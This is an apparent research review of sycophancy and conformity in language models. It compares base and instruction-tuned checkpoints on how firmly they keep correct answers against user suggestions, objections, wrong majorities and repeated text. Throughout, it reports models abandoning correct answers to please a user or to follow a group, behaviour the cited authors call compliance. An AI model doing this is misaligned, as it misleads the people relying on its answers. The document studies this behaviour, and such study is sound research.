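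A model may thus seem to acquire a behaviour during SFT when it has mainly learned to express it. The July researchers also tested OLMo-2 at each stage and found that its flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Much of that jump probably came from the format, since in October's plain-text test the base model flipped on 33% of the shared items and the final instruct model on 43%.

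*The One-Word Census* measured how often models give the same answers as one another. OLMo 3.1 32B's base version gave the most popular answer 23% of the time, and its SFT checkpoint did so 54% of the time. However, the researcher sampled the base model in a raw document format and the SFT checkpoint in an assistant format, and noted that part of the step from base to SFT is "learning to answer at all".

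To separate the two effects, he had each checkpoint score a short list of common answers for every category. Both versions ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories, although SFT raised the probability the model gave it. The base model had already favoured the popular answer more often than its written replies showed.

### Did tuning change the parts that follow cues?

Gupta and colleagues also tested which attention heads make the models follow a cue. They took prompts on which the model had flipped and replaced each head's output at the answer position, one head at a time, with its output on the same question without the cue. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped cause the flip.

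In three instruct models, replacing the outputs of the eight most influential heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the flips across four kinds of cue. Replacing the outputs of eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The effect was weaker in Qwen-2.5-14B, where replacing the top eight reversed 44%.

If tuning had built the tendency into these heads, restoring their original weights should make an instruct model choose the cued option less often. The researchers copied part of the base model's weights for six of the heads into Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. It chose the cued option 81% to 82% of the time with the copied weights and 80% without them. A similar weight transfer in Gemma-2-2B also had little effect.

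The researchers also tried the reverse transplant, giving Llama's base model the first 12 layers of the SFT checkpoint, which process the prompt before the influential heads use it. The base model's accuracy in the chat template rose from 3% to 72%, and it chose the cued option on 90% of prompts instead of 21%, so copied weights can change behaviour. The result fits the idea that tuning mainly taught the model to read the chat format.

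The transplant into the SFT checkpoint doesn't show that tuning left the mechanism unchanged, because it covered only some of the heads' weights and the transplanted heads still received input from layers that tuning had altered. The heads may also help models choose among option letters in general. When models answered questions without options, replacing the same heads' outputs reversed only 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

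### A rise in the final stage

The format problem largely disappears after SFT, because every later checkpoint can answer in the chat template. Gupta and colleagues compared models after DPO with the same models after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They measured how much a cue naming a wrong option raised the probability the model gave that option. This probability can change even when the model's answer doesn't.

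The cue's effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons across different sizes of Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The increases ranged from 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points in Tülu 3 8B and from 3.6 to 11.6 in OLMo-2 7B. The only comparison without an increase was in Tülu 3 70B, whose weights had changed 45 times less during this stage than the 8B model's.

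Like the late rise in OLMo 3's opinion score, this increase doesn't fit the preference-training view, but its size varied with the cue. In Tülu 3 8B, the effect of a user's suggestion rose by 0.9 points, which could be chance, while the effect of a wrongly solved example rose by 13.2 points. In OLMo-2 7B, the effect of a user's suggestion rose by 4.2 points. These results don't show how the training stage changes a model's response to several speakers.

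To find out what had changed, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B, this moved the effect of a user's suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In Tülu 3, swapping a single later layer did almost as much, so the change wasn't confined to those six layers.

Even if a model's tendency to be swayed by cues comes from pretraining, later training can make it considerably stronger or weaker. Meta built its instruct model from the same Llama base as Tülu 3 8B, but cues affected it 15 to 16 points less than they affected Tülu 3's final version.

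### What a fair comparison needs

An experimenter should test both versions of a model in both formats. Plain text gives a base model a chance to answer, while the chat template shows how the instruct model behaves in normal use. OLMo-2's instruct version flipped on 43% of shared items in plain text and 77% in the chat template. The items differed between formats, but a plain-text test alone could still make such a model look much steadier than it would be in normal use.

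Each question needs more than one wording, particularly for a base model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study on a different subject, how pretraining text about AI affects models' choices between safe and unsafe actions. They asked every question in eight ways, combining four wordings with both orders of the two options, and reported the average and its standard error. One of their changes was to replace "Answer:" with "Response:".

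For a four-option majority question, each option should appear under each letter equally often. Otherwise, a model that tends to answer A will seem to follow every majority that chooses A. The experimenter should use the same arrangement with and without the majority, so that the effect of changing an option's letter isn't mistaken for the effect of the majority.

Tice and colleagues also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions near the end of pretraining so that their base models would know the format, and they reused the same data in chat form during SFT. This makes the stages easier to compare, but only researchers who train their own models can do it. The added data could also change the behaviour under study, since OLMo 3 became more deferential when its mid-training introduced instructions and responses.

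Studies should report each version's accuracy without a majority alongside its yielding rate, for every format. If a base model gets only 12% of four-option questions right, when guessing would get about 25%, even its correct answers could be guesses. Requiring a correct answer under several wordings and option orders would remove many lucky guesses and most correct answers that depend on a bias toward one letter.

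An experimenter should also run the scattered-answer control from *Conformity in Large Language Models* on the base version. Suppose a base model keeps 60% of its known answers against six participants who agree with one another and 65% against six who don't, while its instruct version keeps 75% and 95%. The base model loses more answers to the majority, but agreement among the participants accounts for only 5 points of its loss, compared with 20 points of the instruct model's. Without the control, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that agreement affects the instruct model less.

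Finally, the experimenter should count the outputs that contain no usable answer. Counting them as resistance makes the model look steadier, while discarding them leaves only the questions on which the prompt worked. If the experimenter scores the four answer letters instead, the equivalent figure is their total probability before rescaling. In the July experiments, OLMo-2's instruct version flipped on 866 items after an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer and kept its original answer on 242. Its base version had no items in either group because base models rarely produced a usable letter after such an argument, so this cue added nothing to its count of flips.

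## Whether yielding less often means being influenced less

Even with a fair prompt, a yielding rate doesn't show how strongly other speakers influenced a model. A model changes its answer only when their influence outweighs its initial preference. An instruct model could yield less often than its base version because it gives other speakers less weight, or because its initial preference is stronger.

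### Firmness and push

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately. They read the probabilities a model gives to the option letters, first for the question alone (p₀) and then with a suggestion added (p). If a is the model's own answer and x is the suggested one, then

firmness = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = firmness − [log p(a) − log p(x)]

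Firmness is how strongly the model favors its own answer over the suggested one before the suggestion, and push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Both are measured in log-odds, using natural logarithms, so a model with a firmness of 1 gives its own answer 2.7 times the probability of the suggested one, and a model with a firmness of 6 gives it about 400 times the probability.

To replace the model's answer, the suggested option must become at least as likely as that answer, so a flip requires a push at least as large as the firmness. A push that large doesn't guarantee a flip to the suggested option, because a third option can end up more likely than both.

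Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 on a question and its instruct version has a lead of 6. The same suggestion pushes the base model by 1.5 and the instruct model by 3.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before the suggestion | 1 | 6 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3 |
| Lead after the suggestion | −0.5 | 3 |
| Probability of own answer rather than the suggested one, before | 73% | 99.8% |
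| The same probability, after | 38% | 95% |
| Result | flips | keeps its answer |

The suggestion pushed the instruct model twice as far as the base model, yet only the base model changed its answer. Measured in probability, the base model moved more, losing 35 percentage points while the instruct model lost less than 5. Which model the suggestion influenced more therefore depends on the scale.

The argument for measuring influence in log-odds is that evidence adds up on that scale. Suppose a speaker picks the right option 70% of the time and each of three wrong options 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an ideal reader should move its log-odds towards the speaker's choice by ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.9, whatever it believed before. Six such speakers, working independently, would add 11.7, enough to overturn a log-odds lead of 6 for another option. A model that switches to a unanimous group's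 answer may therefore be responding sensibly to the evidence, if there is reason to think the speakers are independent and usually right.

### Firmer answers after post-training

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They covered every training stage for OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, but only the base and instruct versions for Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set Sharma and colleagues had used to study sycophancy.

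Before each question, the researchers inserted one sentence naming an option, such as "I think the answer is B." They varied who made the claim, how reliable that source was and how forcefully the claim was worded. The source was a user, another individual or a note, never a majority. For each question, the inserted sentence named the same wrong option for every checkpoint, and the correct answer fell on each letter equally often.

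Post-training made the models much firmer, increasing the median lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. The lead grew at every stage in OLMo-2, while in Tülu 3 it grew during SFT and DPO but not during the final stage, reinforcement learning.

Post-training hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, so most of the drop in yielding there can't reflect extra knowledge. Mistral got 58% of the questions right before and after, Qwen2.5 got 71% both times, and Llama-3.1 rose only from 64% to 67%. Accuracy rose more on TruthfulQA, where Llama-3.1 improved by 17 points. In the released models, the median probability of the chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

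Within one checkpoint, the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between the answers the model held least and most firmly, while the lead grew several-fold. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mainly on the lead. Post-trained checkpoints flipped less often than their base versions, but the suggestion didn't push them less.

These results don't depend much on the prompt format. Moving the base models into a chat template changed their median lead by less than 0.5, except in Llama-3.1, where it fell by up to 1.3. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that Llama's base model could barely answer questions in a chat template. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues had already written "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. But the template did raise the lead of two instruct models. Mistral's rose from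 5–8 in plain text to 14–16 in chat, and Qwen2.5's from 7–10 to 11–12.

Size doesn't explain the difference either. Yao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion. The base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 at every size, and in plain text the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter instruct model (3.5 against 5.0). The push didn't shrink as models grew. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, both firm and hard to influence. In plain text it had a lead of 10.4, and the user's plain statement pushed it by only 0.75.

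### Who makes the claim

Post-training seems to have changed little about whose claims models follow, whereas teaching them to defer might have changed this. Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences by how far each pushed a model towards a wrong answer, then checked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor had more effect than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The result went the same way in a base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. The researchers chose the ten comparisons themselves, and three only test whether a claim has more effect than a bare mention of the option, so the figure probably overstates how similar the full rankings are. Still, base models clearly distinguish between sources before any assistant training.

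In base models, the effects of the strongest and weakest sentences differed by only one or two units of log-odds, and much of the effect came from simply naming the option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, and a third to three quarters of the effect of a user who insisted.

In base models, attributing a mention to a professor or the user increased its effect by about 1. By the end of post-training, this increase had grown to between 2 and 4 in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but had stayed about the same in the models built on Llama-3.1. Post-training therefore made models in three of the five lineages both firmer and more responsive to certain sources, but a falling flip rate would show only the first change.

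No endorsement lowered an option's probability, even one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". A careful reader would treat such a person's choice as weak evidence against the option. Through post-training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to discount this source only slightly. Larger instruct versions of Qwen2.5 discounted it by about 4 in a chat template, which no base model did.

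### After the model has answered

Post-training has a different effect once a model has given an answer. Yao and colleagues had each checkpoint answer in a chat template, then sent a second message. In one version, the message was only an objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." To separate a model's response to the message from how firmly it held its answer, they divided each model's known items into five groups by the model's original lead on each item and compared checkpoints at similar leads.

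Most base models gave up 20% or fewer of their answers in every group, and almost none in the firmest, but Qwen2.5's base model gave up more in its two least firm groups. The base models were also less steady on the two-option questions from Sharma and colleagues. OLMo-2's base model is not included in the comparison because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama-3.1's instruct model gave up nearly all of them. For the firmest answers, the rate ranged from 6% to 52%, and only Mistral's instruct model gave up as few of these as the base models did. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest at the SFT checkpoint and fell with DPO, while in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage. Blank and colleagues found the same contrast between Tülu 3 and the newer OLMo 3 during DPO.

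When the second message named a wrong option ("I think the answer is X"), the post-trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of known items. When the same sentence came before the question, they had changed their answers on only 12% to 52%. Firmness also no longer did much to prevent a change. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model, and the instruct versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral gave up nearly all of theirs. Tülu 3 gave up between a third and three quarters, depending on the stage.

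Qwen2.5's instruct model was the exception. It gave up almost all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, a smaller share than its base version gave up. Among the base models, Mistral's kept its firmest answers, while Llama's gave up about half of its answers regardless of how firm they were.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving up a stated answer when a user objects comes from post-training. They describe the second behaviour as compliance rather than a response to evidence, because evidence should have less effect on a firmly held answer. That description fits how OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral respond when the user names an option. It fits less well when the user objects without naming one, because every post-trained model then gave up fewer of its firm answers than of its weak ones.

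The base models' steadiness may also come from copying. Ren and Wang found that base models tend to reuse earlier answers, and in the second turn the prompt already contains the model's own answer. A base model that copies its previous letter would look resistant to a bare objection without having evaluated it. If the objection named another letter, the model could copy that one instead.

A model can also become both firmer and more responsive to opposition. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* shows that, during training, OLMo 3 became more likely to keep a planted answer after a neutral message, but also more likely to give it up when someone disagreed.

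Most majority experiments show the model the other speakers' answers before it has given its own in that conversation, which resembles Yao and colleagues' first test. In a debate, each model answers before reading the others' answers, which is closer to the second test. Post-training could therefore reduce yielding in one kind of experiment and increase it in the other.

### An independent measurement

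*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Victor De Marez and two colleagues at Antwerp, reaches a similar result about firmness with different questions and many more models. They tested 56 open-weight checkpoints from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The truth margin is the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one, averaged over both option orders, so it corresponds to firmness on a known item.

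De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and instruct versions, using only items on which both versions favoured the correct answer. Instruction tuning increased the median truth margin by 10.75. It also increased the push by 2.67, yet the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The comparison covers 28,704 pairs of observations but only 87 different questions. The reduction may not hold for models in general, because the direction of the change varied with model size.

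The extra push of 2.67 is hard to interpret because tuning also spreads a model's log-odds over a wider range. If tuning only multiplied every log-odds by four, a lead of 1 and a push of 0.8 would become a lead of 4 and a push of 3.2, but the model would keep or change exactly the same answers. To allow for this, De Marez and colleagues divided each model's figures by the standard deviation of its truth margins, which was 3.9 times larger in instruct models.

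In these units, the truth margin still grew by 1.10 standard deviations. Resistance to the push improved by only 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.49 when the researchers allowed for variation between model pairs. Instruction tuning therefore substantially increased the correct answer's lead, but did not detectably increase resistance relative to the scale of the models' confidence. Rescaling alone can't change any answers, so the lower flip rate must come from leads that grew more than the pushes did.

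The choice of units also affects Yao and colleagues' comparisons. If tuning multiplies every log-odds by four, an instruct model's lead of 3 corresponds to a base model's lead of 0.75. Matching the two models at a lead of 3 then compares a weaker answer from the instruct model with a stronger one from the base model. The instruct model would flip more often even if tuning had changed only the scale. This could exaggerate the difference in the second turn, but it can hardly explain why OLMo-2 flipped on all of its firmest answers.

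The benefit of tuning also depended on the kind of pressure. In belief prompts, a user stated the wrong answer with varying certainty. Authority prompts attributed it to an expert, a random person or the majority, and bribery prompts offered money for giving it. The table shows the change from base to instruct models.

| Kind of prompt | Flip rate (points) | Push (log-odds) | Resistance (standard deviations) |
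|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | down 9.1 | up 1.75 | up 0.34 |
| Authority | down 6.3 | up 3.98 | down 0.08 |
| Bribery | down 0.7 | up 3.25 | no clear change (up 0.03) |

The gain in truth margin was the same in all three rows because the researchers measured it before applying any pressure. A higher average margin needn't reduce flips, because flips depend on the answers closest to the threshold. Under bribery, instruct models kept 327 answers that their base versions had given up, but gave up 301 that their base versions had kept.

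One prompt in the authority group cites majority opinion in support of the wrong answer, which is the closest either study comes to a wrong majority. Averaged over base and instruct models, it flipped 21% of answers, compared with 46% for a random person's testimonial and 55% for an expert's view. Most conformity experiments show individual speakers repeating an answer, but this prompt only reports the majority's opinion.

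The average also hides a difference by model size. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, tuning reduced resistance by a median of 0.91 standard deviations, and the gain in truth margin was modest. Larger tuned models were less sensitive, so above 7 billion parameters both changes usually helped. When De Marez and colleagues compared each model under the prompt that affected it most, the instruct version did better in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

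### More than a single lead

A model's lead for one answer on a single question may not fully capture how steady that answer is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* considers the other statements a model doesn't reject, and defines a belief's stability as the share of them that leave the belief's probability above a threshold when assumed true. For example, a model might be as sure that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but hold the first belief less stably if it also considers "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The researchers estimated these probabilities from the model's activations.

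They paired beliefs that an instruct model gave nearly the same probability, then challenged the model three times. The less stable belief in each pair moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. Most of the individual differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the pattern was weaker in base models. Even so, two answers with equal probability before a challenge may not be equally stable, so matching models on their initial lead could miss part of what makes an answer resist pressure.

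Researchers usually can't read these probabilities from the most capable commercial models, but they can ask a question many times and see how often the answer changes. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged each of 240 moral situations 21 times, and then a user stated the opposite view. They compared the change in the model's verdict with a control in which they deleted the user's statement.

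In the main comparison, which covered ten of these models, a fairly confident opinion changed verdicts on average about 40 percentage points more often where a model's own answers had been divided than where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the most divided situations and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. Unanimous situations still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most, because most situations were unanimous.

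However, verdicts can differ greatly in firmness even when all samples agree. Huang and Zhang note that 21 matching answers are compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other verdict. At 13%, the lead would be only 1.9, far below the leads in many open instruct models. Some of the apparently certain verdicts that changed may therefore have been fairly weak.

### What this means for majorities

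Zhu and colleagues found that instruct models yielded less to a wrong majority than their base versions did, but greater firmness alone could have produced this. Suppose a base model has leads of 0.5, 1, 2, 3.5 and 5 on five known items, and its instruct version has leads four times as large. A majority that pushes the base model by 3 flips three of its answers, while one that pushes the instruct model by 6 flips only two. The yielding rate falls from 60% to 40% even though the push is twice as large.

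The finding that models yield less on questions where they are more confident fits this explanation. But the same would be true of any model that yields when the push exceeds its lead, so the finding can't show whether tuning changed the push. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that tuning didn't change it much in the Llama family, where post-training enlarged the leads but barely changed the response to named sources. Llama-3 was also one of the two families in which Zhu and colleagues saw a clear reduction in yielding. However, the two studies used slightly different versions of the model, and six participants who agree might affect it differently from one professor.

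To settle the question, researchers would need to measure how much a wrong majority shifts the probabilities that the base and instruct versions of a model give to each option letter. They could compare these probabilities with and without the majority, matching answers that had the same initial lead. They should report the shift both in log-odds and relative to each model's own spread, since tuning could seem to increase influence on one measure and leave it unchanged on the other. No published comparison of base and instruct models appears to report this for a majority.

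Even a model that never yields may have been influenced. The frontier models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment almost never chose a word far in meaning from their favourite, even after ten participants had named it. Suppose the favourite led the far word by 10 in log-odds and the group cut that lead by 4. The probability of the far word would rise about 50-fold, but only to 0.25%, so in 100 trials the model would usually never choose it.

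### When only the answer counts

Someone who uses a model may not care why it kept a correct answer. If it tells a patient the right dose after several other sources have named the wrong one, its log-odds don't matter to the patient. They also don't matter in a group of agents that share only their final answers, since a correct answer that doesn't change can't mislead the next agent. From this point of view, the lower yielding rate in instruct models is an improvement, whether it comes from firmness or from giving less weight to others.

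A yielding rate measured under one kind of pressure may not predict the rate under another, though. In the first worked example, the instruct model kept its answer, which still led by 3 after the first suggestion. A second suggestion that pushed the model as far as the first would erase that lead. Someone deploying the model with more speakers, or more persuasive ones, would need to know how close it had come to flipping.

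Yao and colleagues point out that the larger leads also make it harder to correct a model's mistakes, not just harder to talk it out of correct answers. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who is speaking. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and other speakers unanimously support either the right answer or a wrong one. When it disagrees with them, a firm version of the model adopts their answer 10% of the time, and a looser version does so 40% of the time.

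| How often the other speakers are right | Firm version, final score | Looser version, final score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57 | 48 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 62 | 68 |

In this example, yielding less helps when the group is less accurate than the model and hurts when the group is more accurate. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, one model responded to pressure by reworking the problem and correcting itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

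Training that makes models less overconfident could therefore increase yielding. De Marez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such training might shrink the truth margin that protects correct answers without affecting accuracy or the usual calibration tests. A model could avoid this problem by responding more selectively. Yao and colleagues describe this as keeping firm answers under a bare objection, giving credible sources more weight than discredited ones, and changing weak answers more readily than firm ones. Each behavior appeared in at least one of their 13 checkpoints, but no checkpoint showed all three.

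## Whether the model follows peers or repeated text

A prompt with a wrong majority states that several people chose a wrong answer, and it usually repeats that answer several times. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of answers with a one-sentence summary, which kept the claim but removed the repetition, their model yielded much less. If repetition alone can change a model's answer, a model may yield without deferring to anyone. A difference between base and instruct models might then reflect how strongly each tends to copy earlier text.

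### Removing the speakers

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (July 2026), Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu tested whether models follow peers or repeated text by deleting the speakers and keeping their answer. They tested six instruct models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions covering science, professional subjects, common misconceptions and logical reasoning.

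In each trial, the researchers asked a question and recorded the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability. They then left that answer in the conversation, inserted a block of text and asked the question again. In the main condition, the block repeated "The answer is X" six times, under a heading that mentioned no person or group. X was the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability.

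Six lines with no named speaker turned 66.5% of correct answers into incorrect ones. A request to double-check the answer did so for 10.3%, and six neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully, did so for 19.7%. These figures include switches to any wrong option, so they are slightly broader than a yielding rate.

In other conditions, Hu and Qu attributed the same answer to speakers. They also ran each condition with lines that supported the correct option. The table shows the share of correct first answers that the models changed.

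| Who gives the answer | Lines support a wrong option (%) | Lines support the correct option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5 | 25.7 |
| Numbered people | 57.4 | 24.8 |
| Named people, speaking conversationally | 66.8 | 16.2 |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4 | 15.7 |

Hu and Qu conclude from the first column that most apparent conformity does not require a speaker, since even the expert panel added only 12.9 points. But the second column shows that the models gave up a quarter of their correct answers even when six speakerless lines supported those answers, so part of the 66.5% must come from the second reading itself.

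Subtracting the second column from the first gives a rough measure of how much the content of the lines mattered. The difference is 41 points with no speaker, 33 with numbered people, 51 with conversational speakers and 64 with experts. By this measure, experts add 23 points compared with no speaker, and conversational speakers add 10. Speakers therefore matter more than they appear to in the headline comparison, although the text alone still has a large effect.

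The effect of a bare label also varied by model. Attributing the lines to numbered people raised the rate from 69% to 78% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 42% to 49% in Gemma-2-9B, but lowered it in the other four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 92% to 61%.

### Copying, evidence or compliance

The controls only partly narrow down the causes of the speakerless effect. Guessing is not the main cause, because the lines still changed between 52% and 70% of the answers to which a model had first given a probability above 0.99. The effect doesn't require exact repetition either. When Hu and Qu worded each of the six lines differently, the models changed 65.9% of their correct answers. But the reworded lines still contained the option letter, so the models may have been copying it.

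Another control repeated a letter that wasn't among the options, such as E on a four-option question, and the rate fell to 15.2%. The researchers read only the probabilities of the valid letters, so they would have missed any tendency to copy the E. The drop therefore doesn't establish that models follow a repeated letter only when it is one of the options.

To remove the option letters altogether, they had two of the models answer in their own words without seeing the options. Text attributed to no speaker then changed 75.4% of correct answers, only 26.5 points more than a plain request to double-check did. The open-ended answers were evidently already unstable, so the text itself had a smaller effect than the 75.4% suggests.

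The number of copies provides a more direct test. If the models were continuing a pattern, more copies should have had more effect. In the same two models, the effect shrank:

| How the wrong answer was given | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated, no speaker (%) | 91.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 |
| A different named speaker for each line (%) | 51.3 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

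A single bare assertion was more effective than six, which is hard to explain by repetition. Hu and Qu suggest that the model treats one line as a concise cue and many identical lines as interference. Adding speakers did increase the effect at first, but it quickly levelled off.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, varied how many of six peers named an answer. Models revised 25.3% of their answers when none did and 34.9% when all six did. The number of messages stayed the same, so the increase came from the answers the peers gave. But each additional peer who named an answer also added another answer to the prompt, so the comparison can't show whether the models followed the peers or the repeated text.

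Hu and Qu think models treat the inserted text as evidence. They support this with tests of two models in which they varied only a short introduction to the six lines. The models gave up 97% of their correct answers with no introduction, 92% when the lines were attributed to "a person" and 99% when they were attributed to a retrieved reference. When the introduction called the lines an unrelated random string, the rate fell to 52%. Simple copying shouldn't depend on such a description. But a reader weighing evidence would ignore a random string, and 52% is far above the 7.5% that these two models gave up in another test when asked to double-check.

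The two-reading design also allows a third explanation, that the model is complying with the user. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models adopted a wrong option far more often when a user named it after the model had answered than when the user named it beforehand. Hu and Qu's lines also come after the model's answer, where the user's turn normally comes in a chat, so the model may treat the "speakerless" text as the user's. Attributing the text to an unknown webpage or a corrupted log didn't reduce the effect, which counts against this explanation. However, a user who pastes in a webpage may seem to endorse its content.

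If the speakerless effect is copying, it probably comes from pretraining, but if it is compliance, later training may have created it. Hu and Qu didn't test any base models, so their results can't show which it is.

### Repetition in base models, instruct models and people

Ren and Wang's August 2026 study of noun classification found that base models rely heavily on earlier answers. They also ran a sentence-completion task and tested people on both tasks. The sentence-completion task used 21 words, each a possible but unlikely completion of four sentences. For example, "James had to see his doctor about his ____" could end in "rash", but only 9% of people complete it that way. Other sentences separated the four appearances of each word.

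By the fourth appearance, the word's probability had risen 8- to 62-fold in the seven base models and roughly 2- to 6-fold in the eight instruct models. As more sentences separated the appearances, the gain shrank in instruct models but remained stable in base models. Repetition thus raises a word's probability more in base models, even when many other words would fit the new sentence.

People fell between base and instruct models. Thirty-eight English speakers produced the target word 11.2% of the time without having read it earlier, 28.4% after reading it once and 41.7% after reading it three times. In the noun task, another 40 people became faster with repetition, from an average of 648 to 539 milliseconds. Their gains faded with delay, as in instruct models. Repetition never hurt them, but it lowered the correct answer's lead in two instruct models.

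If the same tendency operates in a majority experiment, six copies of a wrong letter should affect a base model more than its instruct version. The base model would then yield more without being more agreeable. But Ren and Wang did not test repetition that contradicted something the model knew.

One of the researchers' additional tests suggests that base models don't copy blindly. Each model classified 20 words three times, using the letters A and B for living and nonliving things, and then the researchers swapped the letters' meanings. A model that copied its earlier letters would have been wrong. Llama 3's base model got all 20 right, and the correct letter's average lead was larger than on 20 words the model hadn't seen before. An explicit change of rules was enough to override the repeated answers, but it's uncertain whether knowing a fact would do the same.

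The two studies together make copying an unlikely explanation for the speakerless effect in instruct models. They share three sizes of Qwen2.5's instruct version, and the two effects change with size in opposite directions:

| Qwen2.5 instruct version | Gain in lead from repetition, noun task (log-odds) | Correct answers lost to speakerless lines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.78 | 62.1 |
| 3B | 3.31 | 73.3 |
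| 7B | 2.31 | 91.8 |

Three models are too few to establish a trend, but Mistral's instruct version fits this pattern. Repetition reduced its lead in the noun task, yet it abandoned 61% of its correct answers when shown lines with no speaker. Base and instruct models might therefore yield to the same prompt for different reasons, base models because they copy earlier answers and instruct models because they accept or comply with what the prompt asserts.

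Ren and Wang also can't say which stage of training weakened copying, because they had only base and finished models. They note that identifying the stage would require checkpoints from before and after each one.

### When the source changes and the answer doesn't

Some experiments keep the repeated answers the same and change only who gives them. Any difference in yielding must then come from the description of the speakers.

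*LLMs Trust Their Own* compares groups in this way, using 12 instruct models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven participants named the same wrong letter before the model answered. When the models had no information about the participants, they yielded on 13.3% of their known items. In the other conditions, one sentence assigned the model to a group, and each participant had a group label. The groups were arbitrary colours, AI systems and humans, or two families of language model.

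| Groups | Majority from the model's own group (%) | Majority from the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Model families | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The models saw the same seven letters in both columns, so copying the letters can't explain why they followed their own colour four times as often as the other. Conformity fell more for the other group than it rose for the model's own, and the fall is statistically clearer. People showed the same pattern more strongly in a 1990 experiment that the paper cites. They conformed 58% of the time with their own group, 8% with another group, and 32% when nobody mentioned groups.

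The paper argues that preference training explains this poorly. Training on raters' preferences rewards a model for pleasing the person it is answering, not a third party. A general tendency to please also wouldn't explain why a model agrees less with Group Green than with unlabelled strangers. The researchers think the pattern more likely comes from human writing, and cite earlier work that found base models favour in-groups. Their argument rests on plausibility rather than a direct test, since all 12 of their models had been instruction-tuned.

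Pattern continuation could also produce group effects without any loyalty. If every participant labelled Blue has chosen C, a model continuing the text should predict C for another Blue participant, but the same answer from seven Greens would be weaker evidence. This would also explain the odd finding that yielding to the model's own group rose to 21.4% when a dissenter from the other group gave the correct answer. When Blues choose C and a Green chooses B, the group label better predicts each participant's answer.

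Matching labels can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, the prompt described the participants as safety-aligned or not but didn't mention the model's own status. The model yielded to 19.6% of wrong majorities described as safety-aligned and 6.2% of the others. It apparently treated the description as some evidence of reliability, although nothing in the prompt verified it.

Bajaj and Tiganj found a similar preference for experts. They gave four instruct models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and ethics, then reported how one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had answered. With nine sources, the models gave the wrong answer this often:

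| Questions | Nine experts were wrong (%) | Nine other language models were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Ethics | 63.9 | 38.7 |

Friends had about as much effect as other language models. These percentages include questions the tested models would have answered incorrectly anyway. On reading comprehension, the tested models answered 10% to 12% of questions incorrectly without a group, so groups of nine language models or nine friends changed only about 5% of answers, while groups of nine experts changed about 25%.

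The prompts summarised each group's answers in one sentence, so a larger group changed a number in the prompt without adding copies of the answer. Influence still increased with group size, which repetition can't explain. In Llama 3.3 70B, nine wrong experts moved the log-odds by 7.97 towards their answer on the reading questions, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends.

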